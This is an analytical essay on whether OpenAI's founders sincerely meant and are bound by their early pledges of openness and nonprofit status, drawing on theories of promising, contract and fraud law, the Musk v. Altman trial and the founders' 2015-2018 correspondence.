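A stated belief is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker had nothing to gain from it at the time. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, ended his 2008 doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines by arguing that people should prepare for them. Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

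Altman's post is the weakest evidence of sincerity, because three months later he emailed Musk to propose an AI project, and having publicly shared Musk's fear may have helped his proposal. Legg's thesis is the hardest to explain as marketing, since few employers or investors in 2008 were looking for people who worried about superintelligence.

All three men seem to have believed that advanced AI was dangerous, but someone who believes that may want nobody to build it, or may want to build it before anyone less careful does. They may also want to keep the details secret, so the belief is, if anything, a reason to doubt OpenAI's pledge of openness. These early statements are therefore much stronger evidence that the founders cared about a goal than that they were committed to nonprofits or to publishing.

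Two of Anthropic's founders also worked on AI safety before starting the company. In 2016, Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and Chris Olah were at Google, where they and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on preventing accidents with AI systems. Hwang and Lund describe the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic as concerned about AI safety. Amodei told a Fortune conference in 2023 that his group at OpenAI had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale was not enough without work on safety.

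By 2023 Anthropic was promoting itself as the careful lab, so Amodei had something to gain from his explanation when he gave it. OpenAI, which had no reason to flatter a future rival, had given an earlier account. When Amodei left in December 2020, it announced that he and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Anthropic went on to sell a chatbot, Claude. This fits easily with the erosion account, in which the group honestly expected to focus on research but changed course when research became expensive. But the stated plan was never a pledge, and the word "probably" left the group free to change it.

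### What would break a promise about ends

A promise to pursue humanity's long-term good may not rule anything out if a lab's leaders alone decide what serves that goal, because they can present almost any decision as serving it. OpenAI argued at the trial that its mission required powerful and safe AI, that building it would take billions of dollars, and that donors would not give that much. Leaders could use similar reasoning to justify secrecy, or shorter safety tests when a less careful rival is close behind.

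OpenAI answers that the goal ruled out control by one person. Savitt told jurors that such control "wasn't consistent with OpenAI's mission" (The Next Web, *“They stole a charity.” “He didn’t get his way.” The Musk-Altman trial*). Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly to keep AGI out of any one person's hands, and that letting Tesla absorb OpenAI would also have been at odds with the mission (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI says the other founders rejected Musk's terms in 2017 for this reason. Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million during the dispute.

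So the goal ruled out at least one option, and refusing it was expensive. But it isn't clear that the founders wanted what they refused. Musk's terms would have given him most of the equity and made him chief executive, a job Altman also wanted. Their refusal is a poor test of principle because it also kept power from a rival. A better test would be whether the leaders refuse a step that would violate the goal but profit them.

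The law of trusts shows that promises about ends can bind people. A woman who manages an orphan's inheritance must act in the child's interest, but she need not keep any particular investment. She can sell the family house if that is best for the child, but a court can remove her if she sells it cheaply to herself. Her duty has force because the law has rules about conflicts of interest and someone else judges whether she has followed them.

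By the same standard, a lab's leaders would break a promise about ends if they took its assets for themselves or made sure that nobody could hold them to account. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made both charges. He told jurors that a museum may open a gift shop, but the shop "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos." On this view, a for-profit arm is acceptable in itself, and the wrong lies in who ends up with the assets. Molo later asked Altman, who runs both the foundation and the company, whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman eventually said, "I have no present intent of doing so." The foundation's other directors could fire him, but most of the directors who tried to in 2023 lost their seats.

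Neglecting safety would be another breach. Piedmont Exedra reported that three trial witnesses, including former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell, suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. Such charges are easier to judge when a lab has said in advance what its goal requires, as OpenAI did when its Charter offered to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. If OpenAI kept racing such a rival instead, even someone who held the ends-only account would have to call that a broken promise.

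Some of what defenders call means may also be part of the goal. If AI is to benefit everyone, it matters who receives the profits, and the company's structure helps decide that. Altman told employees in May 2025 that replacing the profit cap with ordinary stock was "a change of structure to something simpler", as quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. Some former employees disagreed and urged the court in a brief to take the original nonprofit form's constraints seriously.

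A rough calculation with invented totals supports the former employees. Suppose the cap limited investors and staff to a combined $1 trillion, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap. With its present 26% of the shares, it would receive $2.6 trillion, if that share doesn't change. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap and would now receive $260 billion. The new arrangement is worse for the nonprofit than the cap if the total exceeds about $1.35 trillion, and better if it is lower. The nonprofit therefore loses most if AGI creates enormous wealth, which is the case the founders said they were preparing for.

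Altman answers that the wealth would not exist without investors. When Molo suggested that OpenAI could have relied on philanthropy, and mentioned that Stanford had raised $3 billion, Altman pointed to the value of the foundation's stake and said he did not believe he could have got $200 billion into a nonprofit that way. He may be right, but he was defending the new structure by how much it gives the nonprofit. A lab that makes this defense can't also say that its structure was never part of what it promised.

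## The view that a pledge binds through what it leads others to expect

When Boris posted the sentence "We will never patent our designs," he secretly expected to patent them. The engineer who read it left a better-paid job. According to some philosophers, and under much of contract law, what Boris owes her doesn't depend on what he intended. He put the sentence where people like her would read it, knowing they might act on it, and she did. If this is right, a lab can owe people something because of its pledge even if none of its founders meant it. It also follows that a founder's honesty at the start doesn't excuse the lab from keeping its word later.

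### Promising without meaning it

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often act by speaking. Someone who says "I bet you £10" has made a bet, and he owes the money if he loses, even if he never planned to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Austin thought promising worked the same way. A speaker promises just by saying the right words in the right setting, whereas he persuades someone only if she changes her mind. An insincere promise is therefore still a promise. John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, held that a person who promises takes responsibility for intending to do what he promised, whether or not he actually intends to.

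But this doesn't explain why a promise creates a duty, and it gives little help with a sentence like "we plan to share our research", which may not be a promise. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon addressed both problems by treating breaking a promise as one of several ways to wrong people through the expectations we give them.

One of Scanlon's rules, which Long Finance's *Promises, Promises* quotes, requires "due care" not to give people reasonable but false expectations when they could lose a lot by relying on them. Ana could break this rule through thoughtlessness. Boris breaks a stricter rule, which Lee quotes in *Scanlon's Principle M* and which forbids getting people to act by leading them to expect something in return that one does not intend to do.

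Suppose Ana meant the sentence but now suspects that the company will need patents. She could warn the engineer before she resigns from her old job, or make up her losses afterwards. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) notes that either step would satisfy most of Scanlon's rules. His principle of fidelity is the exception. It requires Ana to do what she led the engineer to expect, unless the engineer releases her or she has some special justification, if:

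- Ana voluntarily and intentionally led the engineer to expect that she would not patent;
- Ana knew that the engineer wanted to be sure of this;
- Ana was trying to make her sure, and had good reason to think she had succeeded; and
- each of them knew all this about the other.

So a timely warning is enough if a lab raised an expectation without setting out to reassure anyone, but a lab that did set out to reassure people has to do what it said. Scanlon thought this demand was fair because a speaker can avoid it so easily. Thomsen (2011) explains in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* that the speaker need only add something like "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." OpenAI added a similar warning in 2019, when it kept the right to update how it carried out its mission, but it had attached no such warning to its nonprofit form in 2015.

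On Scanlon's view, the engineer can be wronged without having lost anything. In his example, a man asks a friend to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The man would have done nothing differently without the promise, but the friend still wrongs him by telling the story. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who also based promises on expectations, disagreed. She thought a promise invites someone to plan around it, and that breaking it wrongs that person only if they suffer a loss. On her account, a researcher who took a pay cut to join OpenAI may have a complaint, but a member of the public who was just glad to read about the nonprofit does not.

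### Whether the speaker has to take on a duty

Joseph Raz thought that promises create duties more directly. On his account, promising is a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties by an act intended to change them. A homeowner uses a similar power when she signs a deed that gives a neighbour the right to cross her land. Raz argued that people have the power to promise because being able to commit themselves to others is valuable to them.

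For Raz, to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation, which is different from intending to perform it. Boris can take on an obligation not to patent while fully expecting to violate it. But a founder who only announces a plan has not promised anything, no matter how many people count on it.

In *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen points out that Scanlon's principle applies more widely, since it can hold when nobody has made a promise. In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) argues that it applies too widely. His example is Jacob, a high school senior whose country is at war and whose father is losing sleep for fear that he will enlist. Jacob could promise not to, but instead he explains why he would never want to. He objects to how his country is fighting, he has bad shins, and he is about to go to university with the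 love of his life. His father is reassured. Then the relationship ends, Jacob learns that the enemy is worse, he finds boots that protect his legs, and a friend dies on the battlefield. He prepares to enlist.

Jacob seems to have met every condition of the principle of fidelity. Yet Lewinsohn thinks Jacob doesn't owe it to his father to stay at home, though he would if he had given his word. Giving someone reasons to reassure them isn't a promise to act the same way if those reasons change.

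This helps the defenders who say OpenAI committed itself only to a goal. A lab that says "we are a nonprofit because that lets us put humanity first" has given a reason, as Jacob did. If the lab later finds that a nonprofit can't pay for the work, the reason loses much of its force. Even so, Jacob should probably tell his father before he leaves for the front. The example is much less help to a lab that wrote "we commit", as Anthropic did about pausing, because that is close to giving one's word.

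Raz's account does better when nobody believes the speaker. Scanlon discussed a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his friend no longer expects him to keep them. If promises bind only through expectations, it is hard to see why the pal must keep his latest promise. Labs could then escape their duties by becoming notorious for breaking promises, and they would owe nothing to outsiders who have stopped believing any lab's safety commitments. On Raz's account, a lab that tells these people "we commit" is as bound as if they had believed it.

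The choice of theory therefore affects which excuses a lab can use. If Raz is right, the lab can say that it described a plan and never took on an obligation. If Scanlon is right, that excuse may fail, but the lab can point out that the person complaining never believed the pledge.

### How courts treat secret intentions

Under the objective theory of contract, courts usually decide whether people have made a contract by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from their words and conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer who had been drinking had signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill agreeing to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking. The state's highest court made him sell because he had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious.

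But a contract normally requires an exchange, and people who read OpenAI's launch announcement gave nothing in return for it. Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise without an exchange if the speaker should have expected someone to act on it, that person did, and leaving her without a remedy would be unjust. The remedy may cover only her losses. If Ana and Boris's engineer gave up $30,000 a year for two years, a court might award her $60,000 and still let the company patent its filters.

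Promissory fraud concerns the speaker's state of mind, as a California case shows. Andrew Lazar ran his family's restaurant-equipment company in New York, earning $120,000 a year. By his account, Rykoff-Sexton spent months trying to recruit him to Los Angeles. He said he would move only if the job was secure and his pay would rise substantially. Rykoff assured him of both but refused to give him a written contract, saying "our word is our bond." It was already planning a merger that would eliminate his job, and its policy limited annual raises to 2 or 3 percent. Lazar moved his family in 1990 and bought a house. Rykoff dismissed him two years later.

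California's Supreme Court ruled that these facts, if true, amounted to fraud. Werdegar (1996), in *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)*, reasoned that a promise "necessarily implies the intention to perform", so someone who promises without that intention makes a false statement about a present fact, his own intention. Lazar could therefore sue for fraud even if the promise was not enforceable as a contract.

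Lazar still had to show that the lie left him worse off. Werdegar contrasted him with Hunter, a welder whose employer had tricked him into resigning. Hunter had no fraud claim because the employer could have fired him instead. Rykoff had no such power over Lazar, who was free to stay in New York. By the same reasoning, a researcher who would have joined OpenAI whatever its legal form can't claim that a false promise about the form harmed her.

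### Why "we never meant it" is a bad excuse

A founder who said in court that they never meant their pledge would be admitting the central element of fraud, so it would be much safer for them to deny that they had made a promise. Yet sceptics sometimes argue that nobody should feel betrayed by a broken pledge because the founders never meant it.

| What the founders say | Claim for breach of contract or estoppel | Claim for promissory fraud |
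|---|---|---|
| "We never promised it." | A defence | A defence |
| "We promised it but never meant to do it." | No defence | An admission |
| "We meant it, then changed our minds." | No defence | A defence |
| "We never thought about whether we would do it." | No defence | May depend on how reckless they were |

The judge in *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants* quoted *Lazar* when allowing Musk's fraud claim to go ahead. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers chose the answer in the top row.

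The bottom row is the weak version of the sceptical view. The law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass examined such cases in *Insincere Promises* (2005). *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, which restates the book's proposals, distinguishes between intending not to do something and merely not intending to do it. If Boris plans to file patents, he intends not to keep his promise. If he has never thought about patents, he has no intention either way, but his promise still gives people the false impression that he intends to keep it. Ayres and Klass would call this fraud only if he knew the impression was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. They also want courts to recognise a lesser claim against people who carelessly mislead others in this way.

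They add that an honest intention may not be enough. People care what a speaker intends because they want to know what will happen, so Ayres and Klass would normally read a promise as implying at least a 50% chance that it will be kept. Suppose Ana sincerely means never to patent, but every investor she will need insists on patents, and she has only a 20% chance of holding out. She has told the truth about her intentions but misled the engineer about what is likely to happen.

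OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. A researcher who joined after that because OpenAI was a nonprofit may have a stronger complaint than one who joined at the launch, even if its leaders were equally sincere both times.

Nobody who makes a promise means to keep it whatever happens, and Ayres and Klass allow for some unspoken reservations. They tolerate reservations about bad news, such as rising costs, more than reservations about good news, such as a better offer. A founder who privately thought "unless we can't afford it" would therefore have a better excuse than one who thought "unless it could make us rich". At OpenAI these two reservations are hard to tell apart, because the computing power that a nonprofit couldn't afford was also what made the company valuable.

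A broken promise alone doesn't prove that the speaker was insincere, since people change their minds. Ayres and Klass look for other evidence, such as a failure to prepare, a history of similar broken promises, or a short gap between the speaker's last assurance and the breach. Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie* likewise advises lawyers to focus on facts from the time of the promise. More than three years passed between OpenAI's launch and the creation of its capped-profit company, which counts in the founders' favour. But if they gave someone a later assurance during that time, the gap should be measured from that assurance.

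### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, was one of OpenAI's largest early donors. In March 2017 it announced a three-year, $30 million grant. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and share responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week.

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger partnership. In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) described OpenAI as a nonprofit but didn't require it to remain one. The money was for general support. Open Philanthropy justified the grant's size mainly by the influence the partnership would bring, and planned to judge the grant partly by whether OpenAI became "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks".

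This donor had never liked OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because it thought labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. It was reassured when OpenAI published material closer to the donor's own view. So even if OpenAI broke its pledge of openness, the donor would have had little to complain about. The donor also had sources that ordinary readers of the website lacked. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the donor's technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

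In a critical blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the grant gave OpenAI public validation more than money. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembered Altman as relaxed, inviting Open Philanthropy to take part in a way that suggested he would not have minded a refusal. If both are right, OpenAI wanted the donor's good opinion, as sceptics would expect, but had no urgent need to make false promises to get the money.

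Later in 2017, OpenAI's leaders were discussing a for-profit. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message to Musk in which Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, described a conversation with Altman. According to Zilis, Altman said that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and that Karnofsky had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, without firmly committing to it. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million. The details are uncertain because Zilis was relaying Altman's account of Karnofsky's reaction.

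If this account is roughly accurate, the nonprofit form mattered to Open Philanthropy, perhaps enough for it to more than triple its support. That doesn't show that Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI had already promised to keep the form. People don't usually offer to pay for something they believe they have already been promised, although they may if they can't enforce the promise. The episode looks more like a donor trying to buy a commitment that the first grant hadn't secured. Karnofsky also learned of the idea well before OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, so he had the kind of warning that most of Scanlon's rules require.

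Some outsiders assumed that other donors expected more. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read about OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no obvious reason to exaggerate in an internal message, so this is fairly good evidence of how an informed reader understood OpenAI's pledges. But he was guessing about the donors, and the largest institutional one had recorded somewhat different expectations.

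### How specific a pledge has to be, and who can complain

An expectation can bind a lab only if people can tell whether the lab has met it. OpenAI's statement that any patents "will be shared with the world" easily meets this condition, because an outsider could check whether OpenAI had refused someone a licence. The pledge to "strongly encourage" researchers to publish is harder to check. A lab that published half its work might claim to have encouraged publication, while a researcher who had expected to publish everything could reasonably feel misled. People can infer almost nothing from a promise to benefit humanity about what a lab will do on a particular day.

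A vague pledge requires less of a lab, but the lab still has a duty to be careful. If it knows that recruits are reading a vague sentence as a firm guarantee, it can break Scanlon's rule about due care by letting them keep believing it. The lab might lose some applicants by correcting the mistake, which is a reason to suspect its motives if it stays silent.

It is also unclear whether a public statement creates a duty to any particular reader. Scanlon's principle of fidelity applies only if the speaker knows that the listener wants assurance that the speaker will follow through, and OpenAI did not know most of its readers. But it knew what kinds of people it was trying to attract. A researcher who asked at an interview whether OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and heard yes, would be close to Lazar's position. A researcher who only read the website would have a weaker case, and a member of the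 public who never thought of working there would have a weaker one still.

A promise made in an advertisement can be legally binding. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised in Britain that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the smoke ball, caught influenza and asked for her money. The company replied that it couldn't make a contract with the whole world, but in 1892 the Court of Appeal made it pay, ruling that anyone could accept the offer by doing what the advertisement asked. OpenAI's announcement didn't offer readers anything so definite in return for a particular act, so it would be much harder to enforce as a contract.

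Some pledges may be closer to oaths than to promises. The philosopher Kyle Fruh argues that an oath, such as a doctor's, can bind the person who swears it without being owed to anyone in particular. OpenAI's statement that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" somewhat resembles such an oath. If OpenAI owed its nonprofit form to its staff, they could have released it by agreeing to the change, but nobody can give that consent on behalf of humanity.

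## What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other, 2015 to 2018

Musk's lawsuit made much of OpenAI's early correspondence public. The fullest collection is *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which a user of the forum LessWrong compiled from court filings and from messages that OpenAI published in its own defence.

Musk's lawyers picked some of these messages to show that his co-founders had deceived him, and OpenAI picked others to show that Musk had been keen on a for-profit himself. According to Calcalist's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*, the suit has revealed thousands of pages of internal documents, and only a small part of them gets quoted. The founders also did much of their talking on calls and in meetings, so the lack of a message about something usually proves very little. In December 2018, for example, Altman told Musk that he would rather not put his fundraising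 plans in an email.

### 2015: planning a nonprofit and planning how to hire

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested setting up a project so that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" and its staff got "startup-like compensation if it works".

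In his private email to Musk, Altman presented the nonprofit as a way of settling who would own the technology. If it had been a recruiting device from the beginning, he could have told Musk so. But he also wanted the support of Musk, who had been warning about AI in public, and a public-spirited plan was the obvious thing to offer him. The email is therefore only slight evidence that Altman was sincere. Its phrase "some sort of nonprofit" also suggests that he had not yet given the legal form much thought.

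By 24 June Altman had a more detailed plan, which he emailed to Musk. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and in unclear cases five people would decide what that meant: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in YC's start-ups, so that their gains would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk replied, "Agree on all". A founder who cared only about appearances had little reason to worry privately about his researchers' incentives, so this email counts against the weak version of the sceptical view, in which founders never considered what their promises would require.

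The same email has a less flattering passage. The two men had a letter about regulation in hand, and Altman suggested holding it back until the lab was running. He would then release it with a message saying that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking a lot about what constraints the world needed. He was clearly planning how to present his views six months before there was a lab. He may still have been sincere, since sincere people plan their publicity too, and the letter might have invited rules for his own lab.

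In November Altman described the planned lab as a Delaware nonprofit. Musk answered that "the structure doesn't seem optimal", in particular because paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC shares would muddy their incentives. He wrote that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity, would probably be better.

Two days later Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. He thought the messaging should above all appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, adding in brackets that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted the announcement to appeal more to the general public, because he saw a lot of value in "having the public root for us to succeed". On 8 December he told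 Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

Musk's line is weaker evidence of insincerity than it sounds, because he was explaining the purpose of a press release, and a charity's director might say the same of a job advertisement. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the founders were sincere or insincere. If 90% of insincere founders and 80% of sincere ones would write a line like Musk's, reading it should raise her estimate that they were insincere from 50% to only about 53%. A line that half of insincere founders but only 5% of sincere ones would write should raise her estimate to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but most of the founders' remarks about recruitment are like Musk's, in that sincere founders would be almost as likely to write them as insincere ones.

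The draft text that Musk sent with his remark is more damaging, at least to Musk, who later sued over the nonprofit. It included the sentence "we believe the goal and the structure are right", which OpenAI published three days later. Eighteen days before sending it, Musk had told Altman that the structure didn't seem optimal, and in February 2016 OpenAI was still offering staff the YC shares he had objected to. Altman may have persuaded him. If not, Musk helped to assure recruits of something he doubted. None of his co-founders' published messages from that year shows as clear a gap between private and public words about the nonprofit.

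On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. An hour later he told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. This supports the sceptics' premise that a mission helped a lot in hiring. The founders seem to have been moved by it too. That afternoon Musk told the new team that their rivals had far more resources, but that "we have right on our side and that counts for a lot".

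### Private reservations about openness

The founders planned for exceptions to openness before the launch. In June 2015 Altman expected an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he proposed a bylaw requiring OpenAI to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. He also planned to mention the bylaw in employment contracts, where recruits would have learned that the lab might not share everything.

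The frankest statement came on 2 January 2016, 22 days after the launch. A correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published version, had warned Musk that day that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the warning to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher whom OpenAI had just hired from Google, replied that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one.

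Sutskever wrote that it would therefore make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was definitely the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Founders who meant OpenAI to share its research indefinitely would not have written this or agreed to it. Sutskever may have formed his view in the three weeks after the launch, but Altman's earlier plans show that the idea wasn't new to the group. The strong version of the sceptical view is therefore at least partly right about openness. Two founders expected almost from the start that OpenAI would stop doing what it had announced, and one of them valued the announcement for its effect on recruits.

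However, Sutskever wanted less openness later because he thought it would be safer, and he did not mention profit. Someone devoted to the mission could easily reach the same conclusion. The launch announcement also did not say how long OpenAI would encourage publishing, so he was not planning to break its literal terms. Still, a researcher who joined hoping to publish freely for a whole career had misunderstood the lab's plans, and the lab benefited from the misunderstanding.

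In March 2016, a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. The founders could have hidden their reservations by simply saying yes, which would have been very good for hiring. Instead, Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but that "longer-term, this might not be the best approach", since it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. So less than twelve weeks after Sutskever's email, Brockman was ready to tell a journalist most of what Sutskever had written, except the part about recruitment. He also promised that OpenAI would in all cases give away "all the benefits of all of our research", which was a far bigger promise than sharing the research itself, the promise he was qualifying.

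OpenAI's practice had also changed by January 2018. When Musk forwarded a chart showing Google far ahead of everyone else in papers at a leading AI conference, Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't measure itself that way because it didn't "encourage paper writing". The 2015 pledge to encourage publishing covered blog posts and code as well as papers, so this policy may not have contradicted it, but a recruit who remembered the pledge would probably have been surprised.

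Three months later, OpenAI wrote in its public Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Sutskever had expressed this view privately a little over two years before it became official policy.

### Doubts about nonprofit status

Nothing like Sutskever's email has become public about the nonprofit form. Apart from Musk's objection in November 2015, the founders' first recorded doubts about that form date from July 2017, nineteen months after the launch.

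The founders' discussion of a for-profit in 2017 followed a need for more computers. On 12 June Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, within a month or two. On 12 July he estimated that the hardware needed to build AGI would cost under $10 billion. The next day Brockman met Musk and reported that Musk had called the nonprofit "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks in his regular update to Musk. On 21 July Brockman proposed that OpenAI be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date.

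The founders began to doubt the structure just after they learned what it would cost to keep, as the erosion account predicts. If the nonprofit had been a front, there would probably be an exit plan from 2015 or 2016. None has surfaced, and because Musk's lawyers had every reason to look for one, its absence is stronger evidence than a missing message usually is. But OpenAI arranged these emails in a timeline in December 2024 precisely to tell this story.

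Defenders have a harder time explaining how easy the change was. In the published messages from July, nobody cites the launch announcement as a reason to hesitate or asks whether donors and staff had been counting on it. The founders discussed the structure as something they were free to replace. They may have done so because they had only ever committed themselves to a goal, or because they had never asked themselves how long their pledge was supposed to last.

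By September they were thinking about how the change would look. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to one of Musk's court filings, prints notes of a call in which Musk asked "how do we transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". He suggested either an ordinary company or a B-corp, the founders' name for a public benefit corporation. He said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground" and that the nonprofit should continue in some form. Sutskever wanted whatever they created to be "beholden to the mission".

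Musk's filing had quoted only the words about an essentially philanthropic endeavour from that passage, and presented them as something he insisted on. Leaving out the first half of the sentence makes him sound like a defender of the nonprofit when he was planning to move beyond it. The judge then repeated the phrase in her summary of the facts, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, at a stage when she had to read the evidence in Musk's favour.

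OpenAI has trimmed quotations too. Its 2024 timeline quotes Musk's proposal for a board under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but the excerpt leaves out his later remark that this would change quickly. OpenAI printed the full email further down. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about the same email. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that the lawyer pointed out that Musk had proposed a 16-person board on which he would have 25% of the influence, and asked whether this was the would-be tyrant Brockman had described. Brockman conceded that corporate governance was new to him, but maintained that Musk never had a real plan to give up control. Altman supported him, testifying that Musk wouldn't sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, and that when the others asked what would happen if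 he died, Musk suggested passing control to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a long email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They told Altman that they couldn't see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also wrote that they themselves had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Planning for success had seemed hubristic to them, so "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success".

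That admission is some of the best evidence for the weak version of the sceptical view. A lab's pledges matter most if it succeeds, and two founders admitted that they hadn't thought hard about success. They were discussing who would control the company, though, not whether to keep the nonprofit. It's also hard to imagine people engaged in a deception sending such an email, especially to the two men best placed to punish them for it.

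Musk replied nine minutes later that the others could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He later testified that his co-founders had gone back on their agreement and that he suspected them of wanting as many shares as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). But only five days before the ultimatum, his wealth manager had registered a for-profit public benefit corporation on his instructions, and it was meant to become the new OpenAI.

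Altman answered the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't go off and do something else. Later that day she added that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". He had also told her that almost all the staff now knew the for-profit was not happening.

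Altman had described a feeling and the other two had expressed a wish, so strictly speaking nobody had promised anything. But they were answering a donor who had just demanded a commitment, and he could reasonably take their replies as a yes. The staff had even less reason to expect another change of plan. Ayres and Klass, the law professors who look at how soon a breach follows the last assurance, would count from these messages rather than from the launch.

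Sincere founders might have been willing to make their assurances binding. Piedmont Exedra reported Brockman's testimony that Musk set three conditions for resuming his donations. The others would have to stay for two years, agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff after leaving, and give him two more board seats. They refused. Their refusal would count against them if the terms had only tied them to the nonprofit, but the terms would also have given Musk more power. Because they refused, Musk never resumed his quarterly donations, although he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020.

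### Brockman's journal and OpenAI's reply

During these months Brockman kept a journal about his work and his personal life. He was not writing to impress anyone, so the journal is harder to dismiss as insincere than anything the founders said to one another. But he testified that it was a "stream of thought" in which he tried to work things out, and that it contained contradictory statements. The entries for just six weeks of 2017 fill roughly a hundred typed pages, and the lawyers read out a few lines of them.

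One of those lines was "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The court order dates it to September 2017, while Local News Matters puts it in August. Either way, Brockman wrote it while the founders were negotiating over shares in a planned for-profit, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2015. He told the jury that $1 billion would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer pointed out that Brockman's stake was now worth about $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, which he had not.

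Around that time, Brockman also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". OpenAI has publicly said that the founders refused because giving one person control was contrary to the mission. Brockman and Sutskever did make that argument to Musk, and they may well have believed it, but Brockman was also thinking about his own freedom and money.

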